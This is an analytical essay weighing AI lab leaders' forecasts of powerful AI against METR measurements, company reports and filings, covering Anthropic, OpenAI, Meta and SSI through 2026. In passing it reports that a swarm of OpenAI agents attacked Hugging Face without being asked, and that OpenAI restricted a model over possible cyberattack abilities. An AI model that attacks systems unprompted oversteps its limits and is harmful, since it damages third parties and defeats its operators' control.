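| Anthropic's blog post, March 2025 | "we expect", late 2026 or early 2027 | Mid-2027 |
| Amodei's essay, January 2026 | "a very strong chance" in the next few years | Perhaps 2030 |
| Amodei's essay, June 2026 | Likely if the scaling laws hold for another year or two | Mid-2028, and only if the scaling laws hold |

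Greenblatt tested the blog post, the only one of these statements that events could contradict by mid-2027. He had some reason to treat it as Anthropic's view, since the company had published it and co-founder Jack Clark had confirmed in September 2025 that something like it still stood. But the result doesn't necessarily apply to Amodei, whose own essays were always more cautious.

### Putting a probability on the verbs

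Greenblatt thought "we expect" sounded like a probability above 50%, while phrases such as "could" and "pretty well on track" sounded more like 25% or above. He supposed that Anthropic put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 50%, but Anthropic didn't supply that figure.

The probability attributed to Anthropic affects how much anyone should learn from the outcome. Suppose a reader thinks that Anthropic's 50% and Greenblatt's 6% are equally likely to be the better estimate. If powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, that outcome had a probability of 94% under Greenblatt's estimate and 50% under Anthropic's. The likelihood ratio is 1.88, and the reader's confidence in Greenblatt's estimate rises from 50% to 65%. If Anthropic meant 25%, it rises only to 56%. A single failure therefore can't show that Anthropic's forecasting is bad, as Greenblatt acknowledged. If powerful AI does arrive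 in time, the evidence is much stronger. With the original figures, the ratio is about 8.3 in Anthropic's favour, and confidence in its estimate rises from 50% to 89%.

Some readers of his essay doubted that Anthropic still held the view. One called the forecast a slightly stale company line that Anthropic didn't contradict but mentioned only when asked. Another pointed to a report that the company projected only $70 billion of revenue for 2028, which seemed low for the owner of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", Amodei's term for powerful AI. A third replied that nobody could fit such an event into a revenue forecast, and that companies have good reason to set financial targets they can beat. That reply weakens the revenue argument considerably, because a cautious projection would look the same whatever Anthropic believed about 2027.

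### Defining the capability and setting a deadline

"Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" is hard to check, since models already beat experts at some tasks and fail at others that most people find easy. Greenblatt asked instead what work powerful AI could take over, and inferred three abilities from Amodei's description:

- It could do all, or virtually all, of AI research and development (R&D), advancing the field without human help at least as fast as people would.
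- In most relevant scientific fields, it could do virtually all the research work that people can do remotely at any given company.
- It could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. There might not be enough chips to do all of them at once, but he thought there would be enough for a substantial share of such work in America, perhaps more than 25%.

He would consider the forecast clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. He took "early 2027" to mean the first four months of the year, then allowed two more to be charitable.

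The first ability matters most, because Anthropic's staff could easily tell whether AI was doing their research for them. Outsiders might find out later, since a company could keep its best model to itself. Greenblatt expected strong public evidence to appear fairly quickly even if that happened.

Amodei might object that these tests are too hard. A system could match any individual Nobel Prize winner and still lack the range of perspectives in a large research organisation. Such a system could do any single job but would need human help to run the whole laboratory. Greenblatt considered this reading and rejected it, because a "country of geniuses" suggests a capable society rather than one capable person. Greenblatt's argument seems right for the 2024 essay, which describes millions of copies working together. It is less certain for the submission, which uses the phrase but not the numbers.

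### Working backwards to 2026

A test in July 2027 comes too late for anyone who needs to prepare for powerful AI, so Greenblatt looked for earlier signs. Amodei had made one shorter-term forecast, about how much code AI would write, but Greenblatt thought lines of code were a poor measure of useful output. He knew of no Anthropic forecasts for early 2026, so he constructed some.

Greenblatt started from *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development and reaches roughly the level of Anthropic's powerful AI in September 2027. He judged that real progress in October 2025 was about four months behind, level with the scenario's June 2025. The scenario takes 27 months to get from that point to powerful AI. Getting there by March 2027 would leave only 17 months from October 2025, so events would have to take 17/27, or about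 60%, of the scenario's time. The scenario's six months from superhuman coding to powerful AI would shrink to about three and a half. He filled in the earlier months by judgement, assuming that progress would gradually accelerate.

| Date | Speed-up of the company's research engineers | What AI can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3× | Engineering tasks of about 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8× | Tasks that take an engineer a day |
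| June 2026 | Almost 3× | Tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5× | Tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | – | Virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | Virtually all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | – | Everything in the definition of powerful AI |

A 3× speed-up means AI helps the company as much as if all its research engineers worked three times faster at everything, including meetings and design work. Each task's length is the time it would take a skilled engineer who doesn't already know the particular problem.

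Greenblatt expected December 2026 to look like the table's row for March, with engineers working about 1.75 times faster and AI usually completing tasks nearly a day long.

Anthropic never endorsed these milestones, which weakens them as a test of its forecast. Greenblatt thought the scenario roughly matched Amodei's expectations, and he argued that any route to powerful AI by early 2027 would almost certainly need AI to speed up AI research. That is plausible, but if most of the speed-up came in the last few months, powerful AI could still arrive on time even if AI in June 2026 was far less capable than the table requires. A missed milestone is therefore weaker evidence against Anthropic's forecast than it looks, though later misses count for more because less time remains to catch up.

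### Comparing the milestones with measured trends

The research organisation METR measures AI progress by time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In late 2025, METR's long-run trend implied that by the end of 2026 the best models would have a 50% time horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% time horizon of about three hours.

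Greenblatt guessed that horizons on an AI company's own engineering work were about half as long as on METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and are easy to check. On that guess, the trend pointed to a horizon of about eight hours, or one working day, on the company's own work by December. The milestones required AI to do virtually all research engineering by then.

The milestones require horizons to grow from one day in March 2026 to two weeks in June, a tenfold increase in working hours, or 3.3 doublings in three months. A reader objected that horizons had recently been doubling about every 3.5 months rather than every seven. Greenblatt replied that he expected a doubling time of roughly 5.5 months, perhaps less, but that the milestones required less than one month. Even at the reader's faster rate, a horizon of 1.5 hours on company tasks in October 2025 would reach only about 25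 hours by December 2026.

Greenblatt also thought that simply extending the trend would be too optimistic:

- METR compares models with good engineers, but automating all engineering requires AI to beat the best engineers on the hardest problems.
- Some skills that engineers need only occasionally may be especially hard for AI to learn, so a model that can do almost everything may still be some way from doing everything.
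- Powerful AI must also do research and other professional work, which he thought might take another one to four years after AI had automated engineering.

He reached 6% by judgement, not by a formula, drawing on these points and giving some weight to Anthropic's view. One reader checked it with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates how likely a pattern is to continue from how long it has already held. If METR's trend has held for six years, the rule gives it a 7/8 chance of surviving the next year and an 8/9 chance of surviving the year after. Together, these imply a 22% chance of a break within two years, and half of that, 11%, would be a break upwards. Since most upward breaks would fall well short of powerful AI, 6% seems reasonable and possibly generous. But the rule uses no information about AI, so it can't account for any reason the trend might speed up.

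### Arguments that progress could beat the trend

The most common reason given is that AI will accelerate AI research. Greenblatt agreed that the effect could be enormous, but expected most of it to come later. AI progress depends on research ideas and computing power for experiments as well as engineering, so he estimated that making engineers ten times faster might speed it up by only about 70%.

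Each doubling of the time horizon might also take less time than the last. A system that can reliably notice and correct its own mistakes might keep working on a task of any length, so going from one month to two could be easier than going from one hour to two. Greenblatt accepted the principle, but automating research engineering by the end of 2026 would have required almost the full effect within the next two doublings, and he saw little sign of that in the data.

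A breakthrough could also make the old trend irrelevant. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025) concludes that most ways to automate AI research fully before 2028 would need one. It estimates that breakthroughs of that size come about once a decade, which implies about an 11% chance of one in the 14 months to the end of 2026. One reader argued that the next might take only four to six years, because the field now has many more researchers and AI to help them. At one every five years, the chance is about 21%. The point about researcher numbers is reasonable, but a breakthrough would also have to be the right kind and take effect within months.

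Greenblatt was most sympathetic to an argument that rejects the trend altogether. The argument was that AI could barely carry out software projects on its own in the spring of 2024 but was fairly good at them by late 2025, so another year and a half might be enough to automate engineering. He admitted that the record of such work was short and that time horizons might be the wrong thing to extrapolate. Partly for this reason, he gave about a 15% chance that AI would make engineers more than ten times as productive by the end of 2026.

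### What happened in 2026

Models improved faster than Greenblatt had expected. In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, which the old trend had not predicted until December. Greenblatt's rule of halving METR's figure gives at least eight hours, or one working day, on company tasks. That matches what he expected for December and also the derived milestone for March, when METR tested the model.

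METR's figures can't show whether AI reached the later milestones. Two weeks of company work would correspond to 160 hours on METR's tasks, and METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

In April, Greenblatt raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. He explained the change in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering). Several models had beaten his expectations, and he had clearly underestimated time horizons on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had expected them to be about four times longer than METR's, but they now seemed to be about 20 times longer, and possibly over 100 times.

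He based this partly on his own experiments. He gave AI agents two software projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years, along with an hour or two's worth of written guidance. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One result rivalled a complex commercial program in some respects but had bugs and lacked some features. Claude had also written a C compiler (a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run) almost entirely by itself. In the derived timeline, AI could not usually rebuild a major compiler from scratch until October or November 2026, so progress on this kind of work was close to the timeline and perhaps ahead of it.

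Most AI research differs from these projects, where Greenblatt says agents do so well because they can write their own tests and keep fixing whatever fails. Research requires people to choose which experiments, often expensive ones, are worth running and to interpret unclear results. When he asked an agent to improve an AI system that was already well optimised, it made only as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week, mainly because it was poor at finding and choosing ideas. He thought that, at the current rate of progress, AI was still at least several years from matching the best researchers' judgement.

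The speed-up of engineers should have been the most direct test, but estimates of it vary too widely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The company's earlier documentation for Mythos Preview reported a productivity gain of about 4×. If that figure meant the same thing as Greenblatt's speed-up, Anthropic had already passed the milestone for June. Greenblatt doubted it. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he asked what the company meant by productivity and said that a true fourfold gain would radically shorten his timelines. METR had found gains of only 1.04× to 1.2× in a study of developers, though it thought the true effect was larger because people who expected AI to help were less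 likely to take part. These estimates are compatible with Greenblatt's 1.75×, with Anthropic being ahead of the derived timeline, and with AI making little difference.

In September Anthropic published a measure closer to his first test. It estimated that the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% six months later. But humans still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The result is also a long way from the derived milestone for December, when AI should be able to do virtually all research engineering.

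The autumn's mathematical results are more relevant to Amodei's definition than to the milestones. He had written that powerful AI could prove unsolved theorems. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model, many with computer-checked proofs, and warned that the unchecked results could contain errors. If most of the papers hold up, AI has met one of the most demanding parts of the definition. But a formal proof, like a program with good tests, is easy to check, so the papers are weaker evidence that AI can decide which research is worth doing.

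By late November 2026, progress had been faster than Greenblatt forecast but probably slower than the timeline he derived for Anthropic. He had said in advance that, in that case, he would expect powerful AI sooner and Anthropic should probably expect it later. The *AI 2027* forecasters also shortened their timelines early in the year. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. His revised date is still about a year and a half after the corresponding milestone in Greenblatt's timeline.

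### What July 2027 can settle

The deadline is seven months away. A breakthrough could still prove the blog post right, and a company may already have a model that outsiders haven't seen. If AI clearly fails all three of Greenblatt's tests in July, the "we expect" forecast will have been wrong, though Amodei could point out that he had always allowed for a later date. A partial success would be harder to judge. If AI did nearly all of Anthropic's engineering but people still chose the experiments, the two sides could argue about how much human help "virtually all" allows.

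Amodei's recent remarks don't commit him to a 2027 date for powerful AI. In a video for investors released on 10 November 2026, he predicted that cancer and Alzheimer's would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade (Financial Express, *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*). In his 2024 essay, he wrote that such advances might follow within five to ten years of powerful AI. On that timeline, his prediction could come true even if powerful AI didn't arrive until 2031.

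Jack Clark has been more precise. In May 2026, according to The Decoder, he put the chance of an AI system building its own successor without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. This is close to Greenblatt's first test. Greenblatt had to guess what "we expect" meant, but these figures come from someone at Anthropic, although Clark may not have been speaking for the company. Clark's 60% for the end of 2028 is about twice Greenblatt's estimate. In November 2025, the gap for early 2027 was about eightfold, between Greenblatt's 6% and the 50% he supposed Anthropic meant.

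## When a leader's words describe the organisation's research

When Jack Clark gave odds on AI building its own successor, he may have been stating Anthropic's view or only his own. The same doubt applies to most of what lab leaders say about research. Resolving it means asking whether the speaker believes the remark, whether the organisation bases its plans on it, and whether the speaker controls the people and computing power those plans need.

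A leader can sincerely hold a view that the organisation doesn't act on. For example, a chief scientist may think that a technology has no future while the chief executive spends billions on it. Even when a company's current plans match what its chief scientist says, the remark is a poor guide to next year if somebody else controls the budget, because that person may change the plans.

Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a leader believes a remark they made. If the leader does believe it, the reader thinks there is a 70% chance that the company bases its plans on the remark. If the company does, the reader thinks there is a 70% chance that the leader controls the necessary resources. The probability that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 44%. Certainty that the leader is sincere would raise it only to 49%, so a reader with limited time is better off examining the company's plans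 and budget.

### LeCun's doubts and Meta's spending

Facebook, now Meta, hired Yann LeCun in December 2013 as founding director of its research laboratory, FAIR, according to Fortune (2025). Although his later title, chief AI scientist, suggests responsibility for all of the company's AI, LeCun has said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first version of Llama, released in early 2023 (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

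LeCun openly doubted language models. When an OpenAI researcher discussed the need to control ultra-intelligent AI in May 2024, he replied on X that researchers should first have some hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat, according to *Meta’s star AI scientist Yann LeCun plans to leave for own startup*. That year he also advised young developers not to work on language models. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. The same month, *Newsweek* quoted him as saying that such models would be obsolete in just a few years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's godfather of AI departs the company to form his own startup*.

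The release of Llama 4 went badly. LeCun later said that the team had "fudged" the published test results "a little bit" by using different versions of the model for different tests. Ahmad Al-Dahle of Meta had earlier said that differences between cloud services explained the gaps between the published scores and other people's results, according to Particle News' *Yann LeCun says Meta fudged Llama 4 benchmarks*. LeCun also said that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

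Despite LeCun's view, Zuckerberg kept Meta working on language models at this point and brought in new people to do it. In June 2025 he hired Alexandr Wang in a deal with Scale AI that cost Meta about $14.3 billion, and put him in charge of a new group that aims to build superintelligence. Meta also tried to recruit researchers from its rivals, with offers as high as $100 million. LeCun called the new hires "completely LLM-pilled".

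LeCun's reporting lines were a better guide to his influence than his title. Before the reorganisation he reported to Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, and afterwards to Wang, according to Reuters' *Meta AI Chief LeCun Exits After Being Passed Over for Alexandr Wang*. The new group was separate from FAIR. LeCun said that Wang didn't direct his work, and that nobody tells "a researcher like me" what to do. He may well have been right, but freedom to choose his own research gave him no power over anyone else's, and Meta could still ignore him. He complained that its product teams had passed over "really cool stuff" from the researchers for safe, proven ideas.

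On 11 November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that LeCun planned to leave. Eight days later he told colleagues in a memo that he would go at the end of the year, and Meta planned to partner with his start-up, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025).

An outsider who treated his remarks as Meta's plan would have misjudged almost all of its important commercial decisions, expecting it to spend less on language models, promote the researchers working on alternatives, and perhaps need fewer chips. Meta did the opposite in each case, and in 2026 it was spending as much as $145 billion on AI infrastructure.

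The remarks were much better evidence about LeCun himself. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, is working on the kind of AI he had been recommending. Its models learn from video and spatial data as well as text so that they can represent how the physical world works, and they build on V-JEPA, a design he created at Meta. He expected early versions within a year and full-scale systems a few years after that. His remarks had also described the work at FAIR fairly well, since he could direct research there and had concentrated on similar "world models", but they were misleading about the rest of Meta.

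There is little reason to doubt that LeCun believed what he said. He told the *Financial Times* that many people at Meta, perhaps including Wang, would have liked him to stop calling language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence. NYU Courant's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026) records that he gave *The New York Times* the same warning in January 2026, after he had left Meta. By then he had a rival approach to sell, so that interview is weaker evidence of his sincerity than his years of saying the same thing at Meta, when it was awkward for the company.

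### OpenAI sets itself two dates

OpenAI's leaders have been more explicit about their company's goals. In a livestream on 28 October 2025, Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI's internal targets were an AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, Altman said the term AGI had become "hugely overloaded" and that he would rather define an automated researcher than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI.

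Altman also made clear that these were goals. In a post on X the next day, 29 October, he wrote that "we may totally fail at this goal" (reproduced in Kellogg, 2025). He said OpenAI was publishing the goal anyway because its potential effects were so large that the public ought to know. Even so, a reporter at The Information described the announcement as Pachocki's "very specific prediction" of what OpenAI expected to have.

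The reporter's reading has some support. Bellan (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* that OpenAI was "tracking toward" both dates internally, and a company is unlikely to announce a target 11 months away if it sees no hope of meeting it. But neither man gave a probability, and "We may totally fail" is compatible with a 30% chance of success or a 90% one.

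The probability matters less for the question of what OpenAI was planning. The company could organise its research around a target without believing that it would meet it, and there is good evidence that it did organise its research around this one. Heaven (2026) reports in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that by March 2026 OpenAI had made the automated researcher its "North Star" for the next few years, and was combining its work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability to build it. Pachocki spoke of "a whole research lab in a data center", in which AI systems would work coherently for as long as a problem required.

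Spending is harder to trace to research goals. *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports the goals alongside a $1.4 trillion plan for computing power. The plan shows that OpenAI's leaders could commit enormous sums, but much of the capacity would serve ChatGPT's users whether or not anyone automated research.

Figures from inside the research organisation are stronger evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on coding agents, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. That is more than $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day. OpenAI presumably pays less than its list prices, but it could have used the chips to serve paying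 customers instead. If it had announced the goal only for publicity, it would have had little reason to spend so much on it.

### Who decided that the intern had arrived

On 6 September 2026, in the same document, OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had reached the first goal, a research intern, which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company "set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements, and published the grade", as Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) put it.

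That criticism is fair, though OpenAI didn't make up the whole definition at the last minute. Six months earlier, Heaven had described the intern as handling tasks that would take a person a few days. But he had called it "autonomous", while the September definition had it working "under human direction". If "autonomous" was OpenAI's own word, the goal had become easier to reach. Altman's post had also said the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, but the September definition doesn't mention a number of chips.

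The definition also sets no success rate. A system that completes one in ten three-day tasks "can" carry them out, and so can one that completes nine in ten, but a researcher would use the two very differently. An outside examiner would need to know which tasks to set, how often the system had to succeed and how much help it could have.

OpenAI measured how often coding agents succeeded by having another AI system classify researchers' sessions with them. It counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish, and sorted them by how long they would probably take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. The rates may overstate how well the agents perform, because tasks with a clear outcome are probably easier for agents, which can often check their own work on them. OpenAI called its measurement efforts "still preliminary".

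Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had involved at least one human intervention. The definition allows human direction, so this doesn't contradict it. But those tasks are a day's work at most, and OpenAI said that agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex. Tasks lasting several days, which the definition includes, presumably needed even more help. An intervention could be anything from a short correction to rescuing a failing task, and these would imply very different levels of skill in the agent.

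OpenAI sorted the agents' output using a classification from the research group Epoch AI, which divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January, and by August agents were also giving much more technical help and monitoring more training runs. One team had stopped holding office hours for colleagues with technical problems. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output, and OpenAI said people still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

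When OpenAI judges its own work, the evidence is weaker but not worthless. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a reader is 50% confident that OpenAI's published dates guide its research. With an outside examiner, the company might have a 60% chance of passing on time if they do and a 20% chance if they don't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a pass should raise the reader's confidence to 75%. When OpenAI is the examiner, a pass is more likely in both cases. If the chances are 80% and 60%, the ratio is 1.33 and confidence rises only to 57%. The unflattering details in OpenAI's report are a reason to go somewhat higher, since a company that cared only about the headline could have left them out.

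The next goal will need a stricter test. In October 2025 OpenAI described the full researcher as a "system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects", according to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*. The September 2026 document describes a researcher that "can work under human supervision". A loosely supervised system could fit both descriptions, but the newer one would also cover a system that needed constant correction. Anyone judging the result in March 2028 should therefore compare it with the October wording. Outsiders may be better able to check by then because, according to the commentator Zvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors who work within the company.

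### How far OpenAI's leaders control their chips

Altman and Pachocki have far more power over OpenAI's research than LeCun had over Meta's language models, but their control is also limited. The best evidence is that on 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, then its newest model, to more secure systems after finding early signs that the model might have critical cyberattack abilities.

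In the following week, the computing power that OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task.) The amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. Researchers whose Astra work had stopped seem to have found other uses for the chips. The decision reduced reinforcement learning on Astra-class models but left the total across all models almost unchanged.

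OpenAI didn't state Astra's share of this kind of training, but readers can estimate it from the percentages. For a 17.2% rise to offset 85% of a 59.2% fall, the other models must already have been using about 2.9 times as much computing power as Astra. Astra's share was therefore only about a quarter when the restrictions began, after an earlier round of controls in July had reduced it. A reader who followed only what OpenAI's leaders said about Astra would probably have guessed a larger share.

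### What made OpenAI's words a better guide

LeCun's remarks about language models and OpenAI's announcement of a research intern differ in four ways that an outsider could have checked at the time or soon after.

| | LeCun on language models | OpenAI's research intern |
|---|---|---|
| Who controlled the budget | Zuckerberg, who disagreed with him | The chief executive, who announced the goal alongside the chief scientist |
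| Date | "Just a few years" from April 2025 | September 2026 |
| Definition | No agreed test for "obsolete" or "dead end" | Well-defined tasks of up to a few days, with human direction |
| Later report against it | None from Meta | OpenAI's own, on 6 September 2026 |

Whether a leader's words reflect the organisation's plans depends most on whether the leader controls the budget. If LeCun had given an exact date and a careful definition of "obsolete", he would have made a testable forecast about the technology, but outsiders would still have learned nothing about Meta's plans. Even a vague remark from Zuckerberg in the summer of 2025 would have been a better guide to Meta's spending, because he was deciding it.

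Dates and definitions also help outsiders notice when a plan has changed. If Altman had promised an AI research intern "in the coming years", OpenAI could have dropped the project in 2026 and nobody outside would have known. Because he named September 2026, silence that month would have been embarrassing. How useful the later report is depends on the definition, and OpenAI's was loose enough to leave room for argument.

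None of this makes the company more likely to reach the goal. A company can give its chief scientist a huge budget, a clear definition of the goal and a deadline, and still fail because the research doesn't work.

### Sutskever and the age of research

Ilya Sutskever's remarks since he co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 are harder to assess, because he has the authority that LeCun lacked but has given outsiders very little to check. SSI began with one goal, one product and a promise to "scale in peace", without pressure to keep releasing new models, according to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. Over the next two years it published no research results.

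In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever described SSI as "squarely an 'age of research' company". Unlike his better-known claim that the whole field was returning to research, this remark was about his own organisation, and he could make it true. He had turned down Meta's offer to buy SSI while SSI was raising money at a $32 billion valuation. His co-founder Daniel Gross, then SSI's chief executive, left for Meta anyway. Sutskever said that nobody else from SSI had joined Meta, but even a founder who firmly controls a company's direction can't be sure of keeping its people.

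His forecast is too broad to be useful for planning. Asked when AI would be able to learn as well as a person and then surpass people, he said "like 5 to 20" years, or between about 2030 and 2045. His definition is more useful, since observers could test whether a system learns an unfamiliar job as quickly as a person does. But he gave no earlier milestones, and SSI has published nothing that would show whether it is on course. An outsider can reasonably conclude that SSI was pursuing the research he described, but can't tell how far it has got.

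In *Ilya Sutskever*, Patel told Sutskever that OpenAI was spending an estimated $5–6 billion a year on experiments, more than the $3 billion SSI had raised in total. Sutskever replied that SSI had enough to show whether its ideas worked. He said rival companies use much of their computing power to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects. But he also said that much more computing power helps a company that wants to build the very best system.

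Eight months later, on 27 July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI and that its newest chips would increase the start-up's computing power roughly tenfold. Sutskever said that SSI had research that deserved to be scaled, as Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reports. Anyone who had read the whole interview would have expected SSI to want more chips once it had an idea it trusted, although the phrase "age of research" on its own could suggest that Sutskever no longer cared about large computers.

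The deal is some evidence that SSI does have such an idea. According to Exame, Nvidia agreed to it only after getting "rare access" to the company's secret research. But SSI will need many chips, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* suggested that SSI would probably repay the investment by buying Nvidia's processors. In that case, Nvidia could do well from the deal even if the research came to nothing.

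Sutskever was less definite about when the public would see any of SSI's work. SSI originally planned to go straight to superintelligence without selling weaker systems. When Patel asked whether that was still the plan, Sutskever said "Maybe". He liked the idea of avoiding the "rat race" of the market. But he thought superintelligence might take longer than he hoped, and he had come to think that people needed to see powerful AI to understand it. He added that this change of mind "may back-propagate into the plans of our company".

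Sutskever had said that SSI might move away from its plan to stay silent until it had superintelligence, and that may have been the most informative thing he said about the company. In early August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to release its first model that month. Late in the month Globes still expected the release within days, and Sutskever had not commented. Baker had a financial interest in SSI and no power to decide when it released a model, so his remark was weak evidence of the exact date. It was better evidence that SSI had changed its plan, because Sutskever had said it might.

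## Comparing calls for caution with filings, commitments and conduct

Safe Superintelligence publishes so little that outsiders have almost nothing to compare Sutskever's words with. Anthropic and OpenAI leave many more records. Those records became important in the autumn of 2026, when leaders of both companies said that AI development should slow down. Such a statement requires little sacrifice, makes a company look responsible, and benefits it if only its rivals slow down. Readers can test the statement against records that are harder to falsify.

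What a company stands to lose depends on the kind of record. A false securities filing can lead to lawsuits. A broken safety policy leads mainly to embarrassment, and the company can avoid some of that by rewriting the policy first. A pause delays the company's work and may lose it customers, but outsiders often have only the company's word that it happened. Contracts for computing power commit a company to years of spending, though they seldom show what the chips are for. Published data can embarrass a company later, but only if outsiders can check them. In each case the reader has to ask whether a company that cared only about its image would have left the same record.

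### What US law attaches to an S-1

Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if an S-1 contains an untrue statement of a material fact, or misleads them by leaving one out. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Investors don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The company has almost no defence, while its directors and banks can escape liability by showing they investigated properly. The chief executive has to sign the S-1, so Anthropic's is also a statement by Dario Amodei.

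The law also limits promotion around a share sale. A company may not offer shares to the public before it files, and the SEC can treat publicity that stirs up investors' interest as an offer. Anthropic (2026) worded its 1 June notice about its draft S-1 carefully, citing the rule that permits such notices, giving no price or number of shares, and stating that it was not offering to sell anything. *Playboy* ran an interview with Google's founders just before the company's share sale in 2004, and Google ended up reprinting it in its prospectus. These rules discourage boasts more than warnings, so executives may sound more sober than usual before a share sale, whatever they believe.

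Risk sections tend to warn too much. If a company lists a risk and the harm occurs, it can tell a court that it warned investors. If it left the risk out, it may have to compensate them. An extra warning adds only a paragraph to the filing. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that sprawling lists are common. A warning about what "could" happen is therefore weak evidence that the company thinks it likely. An admission that something has already happened is stronger evidence. The distinction also matters legally. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent, because it had warned of possible security problems without mentioning one it had already found.

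Omissions from filings also need careful interpretation. US law protects many forecasts by listed companies from lawsuits, but not forecasts made in initial public offerings. A company that privately expected powerful AI in 2027 would therefore have a good reason to leave the date out of its S-1.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Under the revised policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

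Anthropic seems to have become less willing to stop alone. Withdrawing the pledge publicly also suggests that it thought the pledge might soon apply, and that it preferred changing its written rules to breaking them. The withdrawal was embarrassing for a company that presents itself as more careful than its rivals. If Anthropic had planned to ignore the pledge, it could have left the old text in place and hoped that nobody would test it.

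Seven months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how AI might misbehave. Now, he argued, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

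His plan had three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* adds that the evaluators would be free to publish what they found, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security, and that companies might need exemptions from antitrust law to coordinate.

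The first step was the only one Anthropic promised to take alone. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The essay therefore didn't reverse the February revision, because both made any serious slowdown by Anthropic depend on what its competitors did.

A company that wanted only good publicity could have written most of this essay. If every company slows down together, the leaders stay in front, and Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that some readers took the essay for a marketing ploy ahead of the share sale, while others thought it asked for far too little. The promise to admit outside evaluators is harder to explain as marketing, because evaluators with good access may find things the company would rather keep quiet.

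### Two readings of Anthropic's S-1

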